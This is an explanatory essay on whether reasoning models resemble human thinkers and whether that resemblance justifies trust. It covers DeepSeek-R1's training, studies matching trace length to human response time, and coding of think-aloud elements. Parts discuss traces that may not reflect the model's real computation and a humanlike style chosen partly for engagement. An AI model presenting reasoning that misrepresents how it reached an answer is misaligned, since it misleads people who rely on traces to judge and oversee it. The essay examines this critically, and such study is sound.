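# Do Reasoning Models Think Like People, and Should That Make Us Trust Their Decisions?

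## What reasoning models do, and three ways they can resemble human thought

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. These steps are called its reasoning trace, or chain of thought. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, first showed how much writing out the steps could help, according to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025). DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, followed in January 2025 and was the first highly capable model with traces that anyone could read. In its trace, a reasoning model often restates the problem, tries one approach, writes "wait" and tries another, much as a person does when working through a sum aloud.

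In May 2026, a general-purpose OpenAI reasoning model solved a famous open problem in mathematics in one shot, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that this later model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level problems. These models can solve hard problems, but that doesn't settle how much their humanlike manner should count when someone decides whether to rely on one.

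### How a model writes a trace

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) notes that one common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". Given the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To generate any text, whether a poem or a proof, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

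This loop is why writing steps can help. Each new token depends on all the text before it, including the model's own output, so the model can use an intermediate result in the trace to produce what follows. By contrast, according to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*, a model that answers without a trace gets only one attempt, so it can't do rough work first or switch methods partway through.

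A question from Wu, Xue and colleagues' *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) makes a good everyday example. Someone wants to have the car washed, the car wash is 50 metres from home, and the question is whether to walk or drive. Here is an invented trace, tidier than most real ones:

> The car wash is 50 metres away, so walking takes less than a minute. Driving hardly seems worthwhile. Wait, the aim is to get the car washed. If the person walks, the car stays at home, so they should drive.

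The model might then answer in one line, "Drive, because the car has to be at the car wash." But Wu and colleagues show Gemini and DeepSeek models wrongly recommending walking, with a numbered list of reasons why a short drive is inefficient.

Real traces can also look much less like everyday thinking. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026) includes part of a trace from a Qwen3 model. The model had to judge whether "the Eiffel Tower is not in London" implies "if the Eiffel Tower is in London, Socrates was born in Greece". It rewrote both sentences in logical symbols, turned the conditional into an "or" statement and answered yes. That answer is correct in textbook logic, but most people would find the inference absurd.

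### What the training rewards

Developers build a reasoning model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text, much of it written by people. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and give the kinds of answers human raters prefer. A stage of reinforcement learning sets reasoning models apart. In this stage, the model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

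*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) gives the fullest public account. The researchers first trained a model called R1-Zero on problems with checkable answers. For mathematics problems, a program compared the final answer with a reference answer and gave a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, it ran the code against tests. Attempts earned a second, equally weighted reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in their designated places. The researchers left mathematical proofs out of the training data for the later R1 model because their correctness was hard to determine.

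For each question the model produced 16 attempts. The training procedure then gave attempt *i*, with reward *r*ᵢ, a score relative to its group, called its advantage:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of the 16 attempts reach the right answer and all 16 meet the format, the average accuracy score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt therefore gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the whole text of each correct attempt, including the trace, more likely and the text of each wrong attempt less likely, within limits that keep the model from changing too fast.

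That formula does not measure the quality of the steps. An attempt that reaches the right number through two errors that cancel out scores the same as a flawless derivation, and an attempt that is sound until a slip in the last line earns nothing for accuracy. DeepSeek-AI's researchers chose this deliberately because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning might hold the model back, and they wanted it to be free to find others.

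R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its responses grew longer, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent in them. The traces were also hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, which suggests that a trace can help the model solve problems even when it is unlike anything a person would write. The checking and backtracking had precedents in the pretraining data. According to DeepSeek-AI, the model had seen a large amount of written reasoning there, and reinforcement learning could select from what the model had already learned to imitate.

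Some of the resemblance between human thought and the released model, R1, comes from a style its developers chose. DeepSeek-AI's researchers took R1-Zero traces that ended correctly and had human annotators rewrite them in a natural conversational style. They gave these to a language model as examples for rewriting more traces, then trained R1 on the results. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, whereas R1 more often writes "I". The researchers call the motive "primarily product-driven", since users find first-person reasoning more engaging, and they acknowledge that it may elicit unwarranted trust. They also added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the traces more readable and the model slightly less accurate. It is hard to know how much of the resemblance in other companies' models is also a chosen style because, as Marjanović and colleagues point out, most developers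 have not published their training methods.

Users of commercial models mostly see summaries of traces, which are even further removed. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a developer guide that covers GPT-5.5, says a trace can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. OpenAI releases only a summary of that text, and only on request. The guide's sample summary, for a question about the capital of France, includes the remark that "it might be nice to add just a hint of that charm". Anthropic never returns the raw trace either. A different model writes the summary, and on the newer Claude models the developer interface omits it unless someone asks for it. The "thought summaries" in Google's *Gemini thinking* are also condensed versions. DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral did show raw traces in March 2026, according to a survey of providers in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026). This is one reason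 so much research on traces uses their models.

So a person who admires the reasoning of a commercial model has usually read a second model's account of it. Later sections discuss whether even the raw trace shows what produced the answer. That question has become more pressing because GPT-6 Astra, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts* (2026), does more of its processing outside the written trace than earlier models did.

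### Three kinds of resemblance

"It thinks like a person" can mean several things, which the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis help distinguish. Marr held that a full understanding of any information-processing system needs all three. The computational level is what problem the system solves and why. The algorithmic level is the procedure, meaning how the system represents the problem and what it does to those representations. The implementation level is the hardware that carries out the procedure. One of Marr's examples was a cash register. At the computational level it does arithmetic, which is why the order of the items does not affect the total. At the algorithmic level it might add digit by digit in decimal or in binary, and at the implementation level it might use gears or a chip.

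Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, apply the scheme to language models. At the computational level, these systems learned to predict text, and this affects how they perform other tasks. When researchers asked GPT-4, which predates reasoning models, to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in ordinary writing. The implementation level is also understood, since engineers designed the chips and wrote the software. At the algorithmic level, training produced a procedure that nobody designed. It is contained in billions of numerical settings, so researchers have to infer it from the model's behavior or examine the model's internals to find it.

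With those levels in hand, three kinds of resemblance come apart.

1. *Behavioural resemblance*: the model finds the same problems hard, or gives the same right and wrong answers, as people do.
2. *Structural resemblance*: the steps in the model's trace are of the same kinds, and in the same order, as the steps people report.
3. *Mechanistic resemblance*: the internal process that produces the answer works as the human one does.

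Behavioural resemblance means that a model and a person produce similar outputs from the same inputs. It can still be evidence about procedure, and shared mistakes are stronger evidence than shared successes, because many procedures can get a sum right but fewer produce the same odd pattern of errors. For example, probability estimates should follow certain rules, such as that the probabilities of something happening and not happening add up to 1. People's estimates stray from such rules in systematic ways, and Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4's strayed in similar ways.

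Structural and mechanistic resemblance both belong to Marr's algorithmic level and are easy to confuse. Structural resemblance is between the procedure described in a model's trace and the one a person describes, while mechanistic resemblance is between the procedures that actually ran. Mechanistic resemblance requires the representations and the operations on them to correspond, but it doesn't require the same hardware, since then no computer could have it. Measurements of the hardware can still provide evidence about the procedure.

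Behavioural resemblance can occur without mechanistic resemblance, as the case of a horse called Clever Hans shows. Hans performed in Berlin in the early 1900s, answering arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof, and was right often enough to convince serious observers. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was reacting to tiny changes in posture that the questioner unknowingly made when the taps reached the right number. Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer. Without such tests, no number of correct answers could have distinguished him from a pupil who could add. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell uses the story as a warning for AI research in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026).

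### What the human side of the comparison looks like

Human reasoning also takes different forms, and comparisons with models draw on a few ideas from psychology. Dual-process theory divides thinking into a fast, automatic kind, often called System 1, and a slow, effortful kind, System 2. In a well-known puzzle that shows the conflict between them, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. "Ten cents" comes to mind at once as the price of the ball, but it takes a moment's work to see that the answer is five. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) classifies the theory as mainly addressing when people engage in effortful thinking.

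AI researchers have borrowed these terms, often describing ordinary language models as System 1 thinkers and reasoning models as an attempt to add System 2. The analogy is loose because a reasoning model's "slow" answer uses the same kind of computation for each token as a "fast" one, just with more tokens.

The content effect is the tendency to reason differently about problems that have the same logical form but different subject matter. The classic demonstration is Peter Wason's selection task. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the task is to turn over only the cards needed to test the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". The right choice is E and 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number can break the rule. About one person in ten gets this right, and many pick E and 4. In another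 version, each card represents a drinker, with a drink on one side and an age on the other, and the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18. The cards show beer, cola, 25 and 16. Most people correctly choose beer and 16, although the logic is the same.

In a related content effect, people are more likely to call an argument valid if they agree with its conclusion. Ku and colleagues note that language models show the same bias, so the models resemble people here in the errors they make.

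Most of what psychologists know about the order of the steps people take to solve a problem comes from think-aloud protocols, which are records of what people say as they work. Researchers ask participants to voice their thoughts as they occur, then sort the remarks into kinds, such as setting a subgoal or checking a result. These records are the nearest human counterpart to a reasoning trace, but they have limits too. People leave out thoughts that are too quick or automatic to put into words, and asking them to explain their thinking, rather than just voice it, can change how they solve the problem.

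### The argument from resemblance to reliability

All of this bears on an inference that readers of traces can easily make without noticing. Written out, it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The model reasons as we do.
2. People who reason like this are usually dependable.
3. Therefore the model is dependable.

People make this inference in everyday life. Teachers give marks for showing working, and people prefer a doctor who explains a diagnosis to one who only announces it. In each case, they use the reasoning they can see to judge how likely the person is to be right next time, which is harder to observe.

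The meaning of the first premise depends on the kind of resemblance. The behavioural reading is about answers and errors, which experiments can test directly. The structural reading is about the trace, which is the only evidence most users have, and they usually see only a summary of it. The mechanistic reading is the most demanding, and testing it requires looking inside the model. The second premise is a generalisation from long experience of people. The argument works only if that generalisation holds for whichever kind of resemblance the first premise establishes, and if whatever makes careful people dependable is also present in the model.

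Other people distrust models because they think the models reason differently from humans. Mitchell regards AI as a form of "alien intelligence" that works through non-human mechanisms, and Quanta Magazine introduces the interview by claiming that whether a model reasons like a human determines what we can trust it to do and how closely we need to supervise it. People who distrust a model because its reasoning is alien and people who trust it because its reasoning looks familiar disagree about whether it reasons like a human, but both assume that resemblance is a guide to reliability.

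## Whether models spend effort where people do

One way to test whether a model reasons as people do is to measure the length of its traces and ignore their content. If a model writes more before answering the problems that take people longer, it resembles people in where it spends effort. That resemblance would be behavioural, and slightly surprising, because the reward that trained DeepSeek-R1 was not based on how long a person would need.

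### Trace length and response time

In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (November 2025, in PNAS, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*), De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues found that the length of a model's reasoning traces predicts how long people take, both from problem to problem and from one type of problem to another. Their main model was DeepSeek-R1. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, the researchers timed volunteers to the millisecond but counted tokens for the model, because its running time depends mostly on the hardware.

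The people and the model worked through seven types of problem: arithmetic in digits, arithmetic in words, syllogisms, formal logic, relational reasoning (working out an order from a few comparisons), intuitive judgements about causes, and the ARC challenge. In an ARC problem, the solver infers a transformation from example pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid.

The measure is the correlation between the logarithm of the token count and the logarithm of the response time. Both quantities have many low values and a long tail of high ones. With logarithms, a doubling counts the same whether it is from 2 seconds to 4 or from 20 to 40. Five invented sums show how it works:

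| Invented problem | People (seconds) | Model (tokens) | Doublings from 1 second | Doublings from 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + 3 | 2 | 200 | 1 | 1 |
| 14 + 5 | 4 | 100 | 2 | 0 |
| 9 + 8 | 4 | 400 | 2 | 2 |
| 38 + 47 | 8 | 200 | 3 | 1 |
| 63 − 28 + 19 | 16 | 800 | 4 | 3 |

The last two columns are the logarithms, and their averages are 2.4 and 1.4. Each logarithm differs from its column's average by some amount, and multiplying the two differences for each problem gives five products that add up to 3.2. Given the spread in the two columns, the sum could have been at most 5.2, so the correlation is 3.2 / 5.2, or about 0.62. A perfect match would give 1, and no relation would give 0. The hardest problem has the longest trace, but people take twice as long on 14 + 5 as on 6 + 3, while the model uses half as many tokens.

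If the model used ten times as many tokens on every problem, the correlation would still be 0.62, because all the logarithms would increase by the same amount. The correlation therefore shows whether a model writes more on the problems where people spend more effort, but not whether it writes far too much overall.

*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) gives the PNAS study's two main results. Trace length and human times had an average correlation of 0.57 within tasks and a correlation of 0.97 across tasks. Squaring 0.57 gives about 0.32, so within a typical task trace length accounts for roughly a third of the variation in human times. The within-task correlation varied a lot from task to task, and accounts of the low end conflict. *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty* (Davidson, 2026) gives a range of 0.34 to 0.89, but *Thinking effort aligns between humans and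 reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) gives 0.27 for relational reasoning.

The correlation of 0.97 is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers averaged the times and token counts for each task, which leaves only seven points. Arithmetic took people the least time and the model the fewest tokens, and ARC took the most of both. The match is very unlikely to be luck, since seven tasks can be ordered in 5,040 ways. But many other things probably also increase from arithmetic to ARC, such as the amount of material a solver has to take in. A grid takes a while to look at and many tokens to write out. In Arthur's experiment, which used short stories, problem length alone correlated with response time at 0.67.

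Averaging also hides variation within each task. A model could distribute its tokens at random among the sums, and at random among the ARC puzzles, and still score close to 0.97 as long as its ARC traces were much longer on average. The within-task figure of 0.57 is therefore better evidence of whether models spend effort where people do, because it depends on the same problems requiring more effort from both the model and the volunteers.

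According to MIT News, de Varda's group thinks the models' approach to thinking is humanlike in one respect, but not that the models are recreating human intelligence. The group also noticed that traces often contain errors or nonsense even when the final answer is right, which led them to suspect that the real computation happens outside the words.

### Three objections and the replies

PNAS printed three critical letters in the first months of 2026, and de Varda's group replied to each.

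Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, questioned whether models need the extra tokens to answer accurately. They ran GPT-OSS-120B, a reasoning model from OpenAI that anyone can download, at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and also with the trace removed. If the model needs a long trace for a hard problem the way a person needs time, cutting the trace should make it less accurate. In five of the six tasks, accuracy barely changed. On 12 sums from the original study, people took longer over the two-digit sums than the one-digit ones, but the model wrote about the same number of tokens for both.

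They attribute this to training examples in which harder problems come with longer worked solutions. A model could learn from these to write at length about problems that look a certain way, without using the length to solve them.

De Varda's group replied that traces are linked to accuracy and are longer on problems with the features that make arithmetic hard for people. Vankov and colleagues had found long traces for trivial sums, but Hu and Wang cite the reply for the view that token counts start very low on the easiest items and rise with complexity.

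One weakness of the accuracy test is that most of these problems are easy for current models. When Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) later ran the same tasks in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, DeepSeek-R1 got every digit sum, syllogism and logic problem right. If a model would answer correctly without a trace, removing the trace can't lower accuracy much. Extra tokens do seem to help on harder problems. Arthur found that more effort raised accuracy on the hardest third of the problems in the abductive study. This is evidence that traces can be useful in general, but Vankov and colleagues' result suggests that GPT-OSS-120B mostly did not need the length on the tasks where length tracked human time.

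Yueqing Hu, a neuroscience researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, objected that a trace may be "performative scaffolding", meaning text that sets up the text after it without recording the computation underneath. De Varda's group answered that a trace need not be an accurate record for its length to reflect how much effort a problem takes, and that what people say while thinking isn't a transparent record either. This reply works for a claim about length, since length can track effort without describing it, as a runner's breathing does. But anyone who relies on it can't also use the match in length as evidence that the content of the trace is true. A later section covers direct tests of whether the content is true.

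Marin Dujmović argued in a letter that a correlation between the performances of a bird and a car would not show that they share a mechanism, since they travel by quite different means. De Varda's group accepted this. They said their claim is at the "rational" level, which is close to Marr's computational level and concerns what a problem demands of any solver that uses its resources sensibly. For example, a sum with more steps takes more work by almost any method. Davidson similarly argues that systems with different internal workings can distribute effort similarly if each has adapted to the same tasks.

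The reply to Dujmović therefore drops the claim of mechanistic resemblance and keeps only the claim of behavioural resemblance. This matters for inferring reliability from resemblance. If a model and a person spend more effort on the same problems only because those problems have more steps, the match is little evidence of what will happen on a problem where their methods differ.

### Changing the effort setting

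After writing the letter, Hu worked with Tianhong Wang to test whether the correlation would survive a change in the models' reasoning effort. They gave six of the tasks, all except ARC, to GPT-OSS-120B and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B at low, medium and high effort. They reasoned that if the correlation came only from wordiness, changing how much the models wrote might disrupt it.

The correlation between model effort and human times hardly changed with the setting. Calculated from the six tasks' averages, it was 0.89 at all three settings. Within individual tasks it ranged from 0.24 to 0.91, but each task's correlation stayed about the same across settings. Hu and Wang conclude that training determines how a model divides its effort among problems, and that the setting caps the total.

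But the effort setting barely changed the length of the traces. On arithmetic, the average token count was practically the same at high effort as at low. The setting made more difference on tasks with longer traces, but still little compared with the differences between tasks. Hu and Wang warn in their methods section that a stable match is uninformative if the setting doesn't change trace length, which is close to what happened for much of the data. When token counts are nearly the same at all three settings, their correlations with the same human times will be nearly the same too.

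The statistical evidence that the setting makes no difference is also weak. Hu and Wang computed Bayes factors, which here measure how much more likely the data are if the setting changes the match than if it doesn't. The three comparisons gave 0.41, 0.42 and 0.43, so the data were about 2.4 times as likely if the setting made no difference. By convention, a Bayes factor must be below one third to count as even moderate evidence for no effect, and Hu and Wang call their values inconclusive. They rely more on how close the averages were, but the setting didn't change the traces, which explains that closeness just as well.

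It is also unclear whether the idea of a ceiling applies to other models. In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, a study of how defaults and similar prompts sway the choices of AI agents, GPT-5's low setting cost nearly 30 times as much as its minimal setting in one condition, and its medium setting cost about 100 times as much. Repeating Hu and Wang's experiment on a model whose settings differ this much would be a much better test. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) warns that budgets control the amount of reasoning less directly than they appear to, so researchers running such experiments should count the tokens a model actually uses.

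Hu and Wang's comparisons between types of sum are more informative because the problems themselves varied, even though the setting had little effect. They tested four things that can make arithmetic harder: subtraction rather than addition, carrying, a third number and a second digit. With two models and two formats (digits and words), this gave 16 predictions at each setting. Across all settings, the harder version got the longer trace in 47 of 48 cases.

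That total overstates the evidence, because the traces were so similar at the three settings that it is closer to 16 tests than 48. Some of the predictions are also easy to meet, because a sum with three numbers takes more words to restate than a sum with two. Carrying is a better test, because "27 + 35" requires a carry and "21 + 35" does not, but both are the same length. People slowed down reliably for carrying when the sum was in digits, but not when it was in words. GPT-OSS-120B's traces showed the same pattern, and the smaller model's showed it less clearly. A tendency to write more about longer questions would not produce this pattern. The pattern is also compatible with what Vankov and colleagues saw in their 12 sums, if the effects are in the right direction but small.

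### Changing the training

Developers often make small reasoning models by distillation, which means training a smaller model, the student, to reproduce traces from a large one, the teacher. Hu and colleagues compared six students of DeepSeek-R1 with the teacher, with the same six models before distillation, and with DeepSeek-V3, a model without reasoning training. They told the six pre-distillation models to think step by step so that these would also produce some working to measure.

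| Models | Average correlation with human times | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 0.64 | 97.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.56 | 95.9% |
| Six models before distillation | 0.53 | 85.7% |
| The same six after distillation | 0.34 | 90.0% |

The students learned to write long traces like the teacher's, but they did not learn to write longer ones for the problems that people find harder. After training, the length of their traces matched human effort less closely than it had before.

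This result bears on Vankov and colleagues' explanation. If models got the human pattern simply by imitating demonstrations in which hard problems have long solutions, distillation should have passed it on well, because the students imitated a teacher whose traces had the pattern. Instead, the pattern was weaker in the students than in the teacher.

Hu and colleagues conclude that the humanlike pattern emerges from reinforcement learning and that imitation can't transmit it. The table only partly supports this. Models without R1's kind of training already reached 0.53 and 0.56, so most of the match was present without it. R1 is also the comparison's only example of reinforcement learning for reasoning, and the difference between it and the students was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.044).

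Their explanation of what went wrong in the students is also incomplete. They describe the students as inflating their old output by a constant factor of about 2.44 on every problem, but multiplying every trace by the same number doesn't change the correlation, as the invented sums showed. For the match to fall from 0.53 to 0.34, the students must also have changed which problems got the longer traces.

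The last column of the table matters most for the argument that models resembling people are more reliable. Distillation made the six models spend effort less like people do, but it made them more accurate on average. In this case at least, someone who chose the version whose effort better matched people's would have chosen the less accurate one.

### Guesses, judgements and invented words

Most of the original tasks have answers that follow from rules. A model might have learned that certain forms are hard, such as syllogisms with "some" and "not" in them, and might write more in response to them. Arthur therefore tested abductive reasoning, which means choosing the best explanation for incomplete evidence. In one item, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The two possible explanations are that Alec jumped up in front of everyone and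 that Alec's phone rang during a performance. The phone is the better explanation, but the form of the question doesn't indicate which answer is better or how hard the choice is.

Arthur timed 120 people on 160 such items, with each person seeing 40, and gave all of them to seven reasoning models. After allowing for the length of the text, the correlations between trace length and human time ran from 0.23 to 0.55. The best model, GPT-OSS-120B, accounted for about 30% of the remaining variation in human times. Averaging 25 runs at the developer's recommended settings raised GPT-OSS-20B's correlation from 0.41 to 0.55, presumably because the length of any one trace is partly chance, as is the time a person takes on one occasion.

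DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.20, less than any of the reasoning models, but the difference between it and R1, which reached 0.33, was not statistically reliable. Together with Hu and colleagues' figures, this casts doubt on how much of the match comes from reasoning training. Some of it may come from writing out steps, whatever makes the model do so.

Arthur also found that people were right 82.5% of the time on items R1 answered correctly, but 47.8% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss, on items it got wrong. The answer key may be part of the reason, since items that both people and models get wrong may just be ambiguous. But if the errors are real, a person checking R1's answers would have been least help on the items it got wrong. Arthur warns that the match is no reason to trust models' output more.

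Davidson went beyond textbook problems to study decisions with no correct answer. 1,854 people in the United States each saw 15 pairs of invented social media posts and chose the one more likely to violate a hate speech policy. Six reasoning models judged the same pairs. The posts varied in offensiveness, topic, author and audience response. When one post contains a much worse slur than the other, the choice is quick. When both contain the same slur, or neither contains one, the judge has to weigh everything else.

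People took 31% longer over the pairs with matching language. The models' traces were also longer for these pairs, by between 51% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 306% for Qwen 3.5 9B. Summaries of Gemini's traces mentioned the topic, the replies and the number of likes more often. So people and models spent more effort on the same kind of case. Davidson created the difficulty by design, and the posts had a common format, so longer questions or memorised examples are less likely to explain the result.

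For single pairs, the correlation between trace length and response time was only 0.15 to 0.19. It rose to between 0.85 and 0.93 when Davidson averaged all the pairs with the same combination of slurs, leaving 28 points. Averaging random groups left the correlation about as low as before, so the rise reflected real differences in difficulty between the slur combinations. Single response times are also very noisy, because people differ in how they read and how much attention they pay. Davidson estimates that even a predictor that captured the main effect of every feature of the posts would reach only about 0.26. Trace length is therefore a fairly good guide to which kinds of case people find hard, but only a weak one for individual cases.

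On the fifth of pairs where a model reasoned least, it made the same choice as the person 75% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. On the fifth where it reasoned most, they agreed 51% to 63% of the time, and chance would give 50%. Davidson suggests using long reasoning traces to flag cases for human review. Low agreement means that a person might well have chosen differently, not that the model chose badly, because these choices have no right answers.

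The match did not extend to invented words. In *Pseudowords as probes*, Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026) used Italian pseudowords, strings that look like Italian but have no meaning. A typical question asked which of "enfi" and "mavinchi" is closer in meaning to "alcolismo" (alcoholism). People have intuitions about this because parts of a string remind them of real words, and some questions reliably divide people more than others. Chen and colleagues compared the response times of two groups of 60 Italian speakers with the token counts of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini.

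Two models, two prompts and two experiments gave eight correlations between the models' effort and people's. Only one was statistically significant, at 0.28 for o4-mini, and eight tests would produce at least one such result about a third of the time even if there were no relation. Two of R1's four correlations were slightly negative. In one experiment, o4-mini also wrote more on questions that divided people more evenly, which is a hint of a further match. Each experiment had only 50 questions, though, so the tests could easily have missed a weak relation.

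Chen and colleagues tentatively suggest that tokens are part of the explanation. GPT-4o's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits the pseudoword "mesetta" into "mes" and "etta", preserving an Italian ending that means "little". It cuts "silargloipe" into "sil", "arg", "lo" and "ipe", none of which resembles a meaningful part of an Italian word. A human reader can pick up associations from any run of letters. Chen and colleagues also point out that most of the models learned mainly from English. Either way, the result fits the limited claim that de Varda's group defended. People and models spend effort alike when the difficulty comes from the number of things to work out. There is much less reason to expect this when it comes from how a word looks or sounds to a human reader.

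### When problems become too hard

A well-known result from June 2025 seems to contradict the idea that models work harder on harder problems. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple) tested the reasoning models of the time on puzzles that can be made larger step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 3 discs need 7 moves and 10 discs need 1,023.

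As the puzzles grew, the traces grew too, until around the point where accuracy collapsed. The traces then became shorter, although the models had plenty of tokens left. People also stop trying when a problem looks hopeless, so shorter traces do not prove that the models were not really reasoning, although many readers took them as proof. They do show that the match between trace length and difficulty has limits. The PNAS study found its correlation on tasks that people and models could mostly solve, and it need not hold on harder ones.

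Critics answered that part of the collapse came from the test. The models had to list every move, so a model with the right method could still fail by making one mistake in a very long list or by reaching its output limit. Alex Lawsen's reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that some of the larger river-crossing puzzles had no solution, yet models were marked as failing them. Lawsen also found that models did well on a large Tower of Hanoi puzzle when asked to write a short program that produces the moves. These objections explain the fall in accuracy better than the fall in effort, though a model that stops because the full list would be too long is not necessarily failing to reason.

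Reasoning models from OpenAI succeeded at research-level mathematics in 2026, so the collapse seen in 2025 was not a permanent limit on such models.

However, models' effort does not always match the difficulty of the problem. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that models tend to write too much on simple problems and too little on complex ones, and that accuracy often rises with length at first and then falls. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) describes almost the reverse of Apple's result. It covers theory-of-mind tasks, which involve working out what characters believe, including about each other's beliefs. Wrong answers clustered among extremely long responses, especially on the most complex set of problems. A reader who took a long trace as a sign of care would therefore have relied on the model where its errors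 were concentrated.

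## How written model reasoning compares with people thinking aloud

The length of a trace can match human effort regardless of what the trace contains, so researchers testing for structural resemblance have to compare the steps themselves with what people say as they work. The November 2026 version of *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* makes the fullest comparison. It looks for 28 elements of reasoning from cognitive science in 192,000 model traces and 1,346 recordings of people thinking aloud.

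Most of those model traces have no human counterpart, so the direct comparison uses only 30 problems: ten story problems (sums set in a short narrative), ten that ask for a diagnosis and a remedy, and ten case analyses, which involve several people's points of view and have no clear goal. The researchers recruited 240 people online, and each solved about six of the problems while thinking aloud. Fifteen models that anyone can download each solved all 30, which gave 450 model traces.

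### From a passage to a graph

The 28 elements fall into four groups.

| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of valid reasoning | 4 | Logical coherence (the steps don't contradict each other) |
| Metacognitive controls | 5 | Self-awareness (judging one's own knowledge and abilities), context awareness (taking in the situation and the other people in it), evaluation (judging whether the whole approach is working) |
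| Ways of organising knowledge | 7 | Sequential organisation, causal organisation |
| Operations | 12 | Selective attention (picking out what is relevant), forward chaining (working from known facts towards the goal), verification (checking a particular step or result), backtracking |

GPT-4.1 did the labelling. For each element, it had a definition, signs to look for, worked examples and a scoring guide. It marked the passages that showed the element and scored the whole trace 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (present).

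One of the diagnosis problems concerns a close friend who takes a day or two to answer texts, though the friend is attentive in person and active on social media, and other friends reply within hours. One participant and a small model, Olmo-3-7B, both concluded that the two friends have different communication styles. The participant first noted the mismatch between the slow replies and the friend's other behaviour (selective attention), then described how seeing the friend on social media made the silence feel personal (context awareness). The participant went on to say that prompt replies are "how I stay connected and reassured" (self-awareness), and planned to reconsider the friendship if an honest talk didn't help (evaluation). Olmo's reasoning began with its aim (goal management), followed by a plan to break down the situation "the user described" (decomposition), and then the contrast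 between the friend's behaviour in person and by text (selective attention).

The participant used 285 words and Olmo used 744. Longer traces contain more elements, so the researchers multiplied each score by log 368 / log *w*, where *w* is the trace's length in words and 368 is the median length. A score of 2 becomes 2.09 for the participant and 1.79 for Olmo.

The researchers captured order by turning each trace into a graph whose nodes are the labelled elements. If two passages cover almost the same text, a "parallel" link joins them. If at least 80% of one passage lies inside another, the link is "contains". Otherwise an arrow runs from the earlier passage to the next one. The participant's four passages form a simple chain from selective attention to evaluation.

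The researchers then condensed many graphs into one sequence of seven elements, which they call a topology. The typical topology starts with the element that most often comes first and repeatedly follows the most common link to a new element. The successful topology follows the links most strongly associated with right answers. Both combine links from many traces, so there may be no trace that follows either one from start to finish.

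Labels like these are hard to apply consistently. Researchers measure agreement between labellers with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. When Ozeki and colleagues had reasoning traces from a Qwen3 model annotated, kappa was 0.29, and a revised scheme raised it only to 0.48. In the 28-element study, two people reviewed GPT-4.1's labels on a pilot set over several rounds and refined its instructions. That helps, but a language model may still be better at recognising steps that are stated explicitly, as when Olmo wrote that it was breaking the problem down. A person can break a problem down without mentioning it, so the labeller could miss that step.

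### What people and models had in common

Every element that people used also appears somewhere in the model traces. That result is easy to get, since one appearance in 450 traces would be enough and some elements, such as logical coherence, occur in almost any sensible explanation. The frequencies are more informative. After adjustment for length, 25 of the 28 elements were more common in the models' traces than in people's. Sequential organisation, for example, scored 67% higher.

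Part of that gap probably reflects what people leave unsaid when they think aloud, which makes the exceptions more interesting. Context awareness scored 22% higher in people and self-awareness 7.5% higher. (The third exception, spatial organisation, was close to zero in both groups.)

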